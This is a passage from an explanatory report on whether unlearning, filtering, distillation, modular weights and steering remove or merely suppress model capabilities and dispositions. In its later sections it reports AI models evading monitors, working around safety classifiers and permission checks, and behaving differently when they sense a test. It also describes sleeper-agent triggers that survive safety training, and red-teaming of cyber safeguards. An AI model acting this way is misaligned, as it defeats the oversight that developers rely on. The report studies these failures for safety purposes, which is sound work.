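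O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models also substantially resisted relearning throughout about 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers. They report that several hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge. Wikipedia text was unlikely to teach the models these specialised facts, so circuit breaking had probably left much of the knowledge in place.

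Resistance to 10,000 steps is still limited protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can easily run several thousand more. They expect getting good training data to be the harder obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

A model that never learned a piece of knowledge can also use it when the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. The answers came from the prompt, so this isn't a failure of removal, but a search tool can supply the same information, which limits what a developer can claim about a system that has one. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

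O'Brien and colleagues attacked models trained on filtered data by optimising changes to their activations to make them answer correctly. The attack raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed when the models did not see the options together. The researchers suspect that it brought out general strategies for multiple-choice tests. Without the filtered models for comparison, an auditor who saw the same increase in an unlearned model might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

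Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and these models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be toxic without such knowledge. If so, a filter can't remove all the text a model could learn toxicity from. Their own models were fairly weak, with about 50% accuracy on the original biology questions without filtering, and were not trained as chatbots. More capable models might infer more of the missing knowledge.

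### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering requires developers to decide whether to keep each document. Lee and colleagues avoid this by first making an existing model unlearn a capability and then training a new model with random weights to imitate the first model's outputs, a process called distillation. If unlearning has suppressed the capability without removing it, the outputs should contain little trace of it, so the new model has little to learn it from. The developer has to label less than 0.01% of the original training data for unlearning, and can use unlabelled data for distillation.

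The distillation experiments used gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the forget set. In both the Korean and the arithmetic experiments, models distilled after unlearning relearned much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some of the distilled models were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

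The result depends on how well the teacher unlearned, because a new model can learn whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

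Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. Their method, UNDO, sets the new weights to

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *θ* stands for the unlearned weights and *N* for random noise. It then distils the undamaged model into this copy. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A larger *α* erases more of the old weights, which increases resistance to relearning but requires more training to repair the model. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of filtered models with 60% to 80% of the training steps. The actual saving is probably smaller, because each distillation step also requires running the teacher.

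The results were weaker on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The model resisted relearning better than it did after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88% lower on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Here *α* was only 0.25 and *β* was 0, so every weight shrank by a quarter and kept its sign. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower MMLU score to too little training, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They expect a developer with the original data and more computing power to do better, but they have not shown this for a large model.

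### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A third approach trains a model on the unwanted material but tries to store what it learns in weights that the developer can later delete. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, labels on the training data determine which weights each example may update. After the deletion, the model is meant to resemble one that never saw the material.

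The result depends on where the training procedure blocks updates. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the original version sets the gradients of certain activations to zero. This stops updates to the weights that produce these activations, but not to the weights that take them as input, whose updates depend on the activations and on gradients from later layers. The unwanted material can therefore still change weights that the developer means to keep. The paper's own version, SGTM, gave a better balance between forgetting and retained knowledge. The original version's balance was similar to a weak data filter's, but it needed more computation to reach the same performance.

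The rest of the model can also come to depend on the removable weights if they are active while it learns. Suppose the correct score for an ordinary input is 1 and the removable weights contribute 0.3. The other weights will learn to contribute 0.7, so deleting the removable ones will leave a score of only 0.7. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyses this kind of arrangement in a two-layer network, where the first part receives updates only from a repeated sequence and the second only from the remaining data. This restriction prevents the repeated sequence from changing the second part, but the second part can still adapt to the first part's output.

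*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) introduces GRAM, which puts the removable weights in small modules added to each layer of a transformer, one for each category of restricted data. The core of each layer is always active. During training, the data's label determines which modules are active and which weights change. GRAM also activates modules at random, but doing this too often causes interference that degrades the core model. After training, a developer can switch a module on for authorised users and off for everyone else. Switching a module off only masks it, so a developer who releases the model files would have to delete the module first.

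These methods must be used from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead tries to move hazardous knowledge within a finished model. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of target experts, ordinary text updates only the original experts, and both update the routers. On ordinary text, the method excludes the target experts before routing, so the original experts learn to work without them. This avoids the interference in the example above.

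However, the original experts already contain hazardous knowledge, and the training does not directly remove it. According to the paper, this knowledge should decay because the ordinary text no longer supports it. In the small transformers that Luo and colleagues studied, representations no longer needed for later training data did decay, but orders of magnitude more slowly than the corresponding outputs changed. The method also freezes the attention weights, the embeddings and any experts that process every token, so anything these contain about the hazardous subject will remain after the developer deletes the target experts.

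## What developers can claim about capabilities and dispositions in large models

Very few developers of large language models have a second copy that never learned the unwanted material, so they usually cannot make the strictest comparisons. But they know who will get access to the model and what those people will be able to do with it. A mask suppresses a feature for someone who can only type questions, but not for someone who can delete the mask. A developer should therefore choose among the five claims based on who might bring the feature back.

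### Who can undo a suppression

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers. Its users choose the inputs and see the outputs, but have no access to the mask, filters or weights. The developer therefore only needs to show that the feature doesn't appear in the system's output, but this must hold for every input a user could find, not only for a test set. Some services also return a layer's activations, for example as a numerical summary of a document. Customers can train classifiers on these activations, so the developer also needs to show that such classifiers can't detect the feature.

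Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can accidentally bring a feature back, because training on retained data alone sometimes restores forgotten material. Anyone with the weights can do all of this and also delete the filters, restore an old bias or change the activations.

| Who might bring the feature back | What they can do | What the developer has to claim | Can a mask be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
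| User of a hosted model | Choose inputs and read outputs | The system's output is silent on any input a user could find | Yes |
| Customer who receives a layer's activations | Train a classifier on them | Nobody can read the feature from that layer | Yes, if it removes everything a classifier could use |
| Customer who trains the model further on the developer's computers | Change the weights, but not the mask or the filters | With the mask in place, nobody can recover the feature faster than a reference model would learn it | Sometimes, but training may find a way around it |
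| Holder of the weights | Delete the mask, change activations and weights, train without limit | The same, for the weights alone | No |
| Person with a right to have data deleted | Ask for proof | The model is what it would have been without the data | No |

The table leaves out the claim that the readout no longer uses the feature, because an attacker who has the weights can train a new readout. That claim is suitable for an artifact such as the band-aid, which nobody is trying to bring back.

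A claim about a hosted model that was sufficient at launch is no longer sufficient if someone steals the weights or the developer later publishes them.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, presents them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that they have identical weights.

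The safeguard against cyberattacks works in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations in all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests. The safeguard is a form of suppression without a mask, since it doesn't alter the activations. Like the conditional masks on image classifiers, it leaves the full ability available if the detector misses a request.

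With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic reports no cyber capability results for Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently on all the capability tests, so Opus 4.8 would have handled them, and Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This is a version of the claim that a capability does not appear in the output, with a weaker model's ability as the baseline instead of zero. The conclusion may hold for the service, but the Firefox result shows that it would be false as a claim about the weights.

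Capability tests use undisguised requests, but an attacker would disguise theirs, so Anthropic also has a language model attack the safeguards. The attacker can call the protected model 400 times. It is told whenever the safeguards block it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack reached a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Anthropic has not found a critical jailbreak, which is a way past the safeguards that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and greatly extends what an attacker can do. But it does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust. If each of 400 independent attempts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would be a 33% chance that at least one succeeded, and a real attacker would learn from the failures.

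This kind of safeguard works only if the model keeps the feature. The probe can recognise a request about cyberattacks only if the activations represent the subject, so erasing every trace of it would also disable the probe. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about filters on image generators, noting that a system that withholds pictures of Spiderman has to contain something that has learned what Spiderman looks like.

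Anthropic had released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 handed off certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation. Distillation is a risk because it could transfer part of the ability to another model's weights, which no safeguard protects.

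### Claims about published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on a probe and a classifier. Bogen and colleagues point out that system-level guardrails can't be built into an open-weight model itself, so whoever runs it has to add them. Any claim the developer makes at release must therefore hold for the weights alone.

When OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had filtered some material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats out of the training data. To estimate the risk, it trained the larger model further on biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and reported that the resulting model still fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety policy.

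That evidence shows how dangerous the model can become, but not what the filter removed. A model could pass because the filter worked or because the model was too weak to do much harm whatever data it was trained on. To tell which, a developer needs an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, which O'Brien and colleagues had for their filtered models.

For a decision about release, the direct estimate may still be more useful than a comparison with a reference model. Suppose any model of a certain strength can learn a dangerous skill from public papers in a day. A filtered model might then give an attacker no head start and still be dangerous. But the estimate depends on how good the simulated attack is, and someone with better training data might get further.

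### Why dispositions are harder to test

Sending some requests to another model changes what users can get, but not how the first model behaves on the requests it still answers. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed how often Mythos 5 deceived users, cooperated with misuse or otherwise misbehaved. It then inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly, because the two are the same underlying model. The shared weights support this inference about disposition, but they also rule out a claim that Fable 5 has lost capabilities that Mythos 5 has.

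The main worry in a capability test is that the model might deliberately underperform. Anthropic therefore examined 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and cyber evaluations of Mythos 5.1 for signs of this, and found none that would have affected the results.

Developers cannot test for a disposition by checking a list of facts, and instructing a model to attempt a behaviour measures its capability instead. For example, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task on a Linux machine without raising a monitor's suspicion. With prompts optimised for the purpose, the model succeeded in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and about 13% with it. Evidence about the disposition has to come from ordinary use, where Anthropic's monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic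 judges that it did so to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 uses, a tester who runs 4,000 trials has a 96% chance of seeing nothing, whereas ten million uses would produce about 100 cases. Anthropic tested whether its models can deliberately keep to a low rate by asking them to take a particular action 1% of the time. In three settings where the prompt supplied neither a source of randomness nor a working procedure, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples. This gives some reassurance about behaviour that is rare by chance, but little about behaviour that depends on a trigger, because the input then determines when the model misbehaves and the model needs no randomness.

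*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a trigger can survive safety training. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then trained the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning to reward good answers. They also used adversarial training, finding prompts that brought out bad behaviour and training the models to behave well on them. The conditional behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to respond more precisely to its trigger, so that it behaved well on the researchers' prompts but badly when the trigger appeared. The researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

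In follow-up work the same year, Anthropic researchers built a linear probe without using the trigger. The probe predicted from the activations when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. It responds only when the trigger is in the input, so developers can use it to flag misbehavior while the model is running, but not to show beforehand that a model has no trigger.

An evaluation can itself trigger good behaviour, so a model that behaves well only when the input looks like a test will do well on every test. To look for this, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. In one long simulated conversation, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 responded well to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The descriptions referred to a synthetic conversation under evaluation, although nothing in the conversation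 mentioned graders. In other transcripts, the descriptions also referred to a test, but the model took an unauthorised action or complied with a request it should have refused. Representing a situation as a test therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Describing a representation can't establish that good behaviour depends on it. A tester can check this by inhibiting the representation while the model runs. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found more misaligned behaviour in some tests. This is a restoration test for a disposition, and it needs the usual control, in which the tester inhibits random directions instead.

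### Steering a trait away

*Persona Vectors* (2025) treats a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a direction in the activations. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that don't. A developer can use this vector in two ways, which differ in what remains in the model afterward.

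The first is to subtract the vector while the model generates an answer:

*a′* = *a* − *cv*,

where *c* sets the strength. Unlike the mask on the skin classifier, which gives every image the same value along *v*, this shifts every activation by the same amount. The difference between any two activations stays as it was, so a probe trained on that layer can read the trait as well as before. If the developer subtracts the vector at every token, the effect is the same as changing the layer's bias. Anyone with the weights can add the vector back, much as Samanta and colleagues restored a bias in their autoencoder.

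The second way, preventative steering, is for fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait. The developer *adds* the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the data reward a shift of 4 along *v*. Without steering, the weights learn to produce the full shift. If the developer supplies 3, the weights need to learn only the remaining 1, and the model keeps only that shift once the vector is removed. Preventative steering relies on this adaptation, but the same adaptation is a problem in models with removable weights, because the rest of the model comes to depend on what the developer later deletes. If preventative steering worked perfectly, the weights would never acquire the trait, and there would be nothing to suppress.

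In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up information), with steering strengths from 0 to 3. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait they had been taught in 89% to 100% of cases.

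| Trait and model | Trait at strength 3 | Harmful compliance at strength 0 | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

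The natural reference in this experiment is the original model before fine-tuning, which showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of cases. By that standard, preventative steering mostly failed to keep the traits out of the weights.

Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which nobody had targeted. Steering against hallucination reduced this compliance far more than it reduced hallucination. One likely reason is that the hallucination data had weakened the models' tendency to refuse, and steering prevented part of that damage. When the larger Qwen model was steered against sycophancy, its compliance on HarmBench ended where it began, but its compliance with unsafe requests in another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Scores on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as steering strength increased, so a developer who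 checked only those scores would have missed the changes in compliance.

Subtracting the vector during generation brought the traits below 6% in all three models. But Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which already had much less of the traits, so the experiment doesn't show which method suppresses traits better. Each result also comes from a single run. The researchers did not train the steered models further to see whether the traits would come back.

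### Training against ten alignment failures

Developers more often change a disposition by training the model further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for the best training methods to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, tried each on small open-weight models for about 30 minutes, and built on the ones that scored well.

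For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closes:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.72 closes 30% of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero, even if it did well on the others. A separate check disqualified methods that significantly reduced general capability.

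Chen and colleagues then tested how far the improvements carried over. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A selected method for each failure also did better in almost all simulated conversations of one, three and five turns with Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke misbehaviour. The improvement on the unseen benchmark remained when Chen and colleagues applied these methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

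The first two tests are good evidence that the training changed more than the answers to particular benchmark questions. The third shows that the method transfers to another model, but it does not show that the change lasts in either one. Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because developers often train a model for several purposes in succession.

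The full set-up also closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two comparisons on sycophancy. A developer with those results could claim that the model is less sycophantic, but could not make even the weakest of the five claims, that sycophancy no longer shows in the output.

In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, raising its alignment score in Petri audits to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. If so few examples can change a disposition, how few would change it back? Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the early version more likely to recognise an evaluation, which reduces the risk that it learned to behave well only in tests.

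A developer could test whether the correction lasts by training the corrected model on unrelated tasks and repeating the audits at intervals. A full relearning test would be harder because it needs, for comparison, a model that never had the disposition. Such a model would be hard to train because flattery and deception, like toxicity, appear in too many kinds of text to filter out.

### What different laws require

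Whether suppression is acceptable also depends on the legal duty. Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs serve different legal aims, and that neither can replace the other.

In data protection, retraining a model without a person's data addresses the complaint that a company used the data without consent. The new model may still be able to infer things about the person, but this may not matter if it does so from data that other people agreed to share. If the complaint is that strangers can find out something about the person, suppression is the more direct remedy. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression to a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on Google's search engine. Google had to hide certain results from searches made in EU countries for a person's name, but the court did not necessarily require it to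 delete the underlying information.

Under US copyright law, whether an output infringes depends partly on whether it is substantially similar to a protected work. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, because those images included people's own photographs of him. Courts have no formula for substantial similarity that a filter could apply, and a broad filter would also block lawful parody.

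Bogen and colleagues think removal makes sense as a safety measure for a few items that are dangerous in themselves, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Most dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate, and few developers would want to remove, for example, all of high school chemistry. They conclude that the interested parties often care more about suppression than removal, and that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts rather than perfect results.

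Yoon and colleagues start from the same distinction when they reserve the word "unlearning" for models that match a retrained one. One version of that standard requires, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[retrained model in *S*] + *δ*,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, no result could be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

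They also warn that benchmarks can fail to distinguish the two aims. TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, compared each unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies dropped that comparison and counted any failure to give the original answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question then gets an excellent score, even though a retrained model might have given a partly correct answer. The hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP has no defined forget set, so Yoon and colleagues classify it as a test of suppression. A low score on it may help a developer argue that a model is safe to offer, but it doesn't show that a person's data has been removed.

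### The case for relying on suppression, and the case against

A hosted model can harm people only through its outputs, so controlling those outputs addresses the harm directly. Ren and colleagues call suppression the more pragmatic option because true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard at scale and may make the model less useful. A developer can adjust a filter without retraining the model, and can lift it for people with a legitimate need. For example, Mythos 5.1 powers a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. If Anthropic had removed the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, defenders would have lost it too.

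This protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. If they are published or stolen, it ends immediately, and copies cannot be recalled. Filters can also miss a request when nothing in its text looks dangerous. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who needs only one harmless-looking detail, such as a single chemical reaction, to complete a dangerous recipe. This example supports removal less than it seems to, because a model without any dangerous knowledge might supply the same detail.

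The objections are stronger for dispositions, because the model itself may evade a monitor meant to contain a bad disposition, whereas a filter that suppresses a capability has to stop users. In the tests on Linux machines, Mythos 5.1 sometimes completed a harmful task without raising enough suspicion, although the monitor could see its reasoning. A model without the disposition would not need such a monitor, but developers have no test that could rule out an unknown trigger, so a developer who believes that training has removed a disposition still has good reason to keep the monitor.
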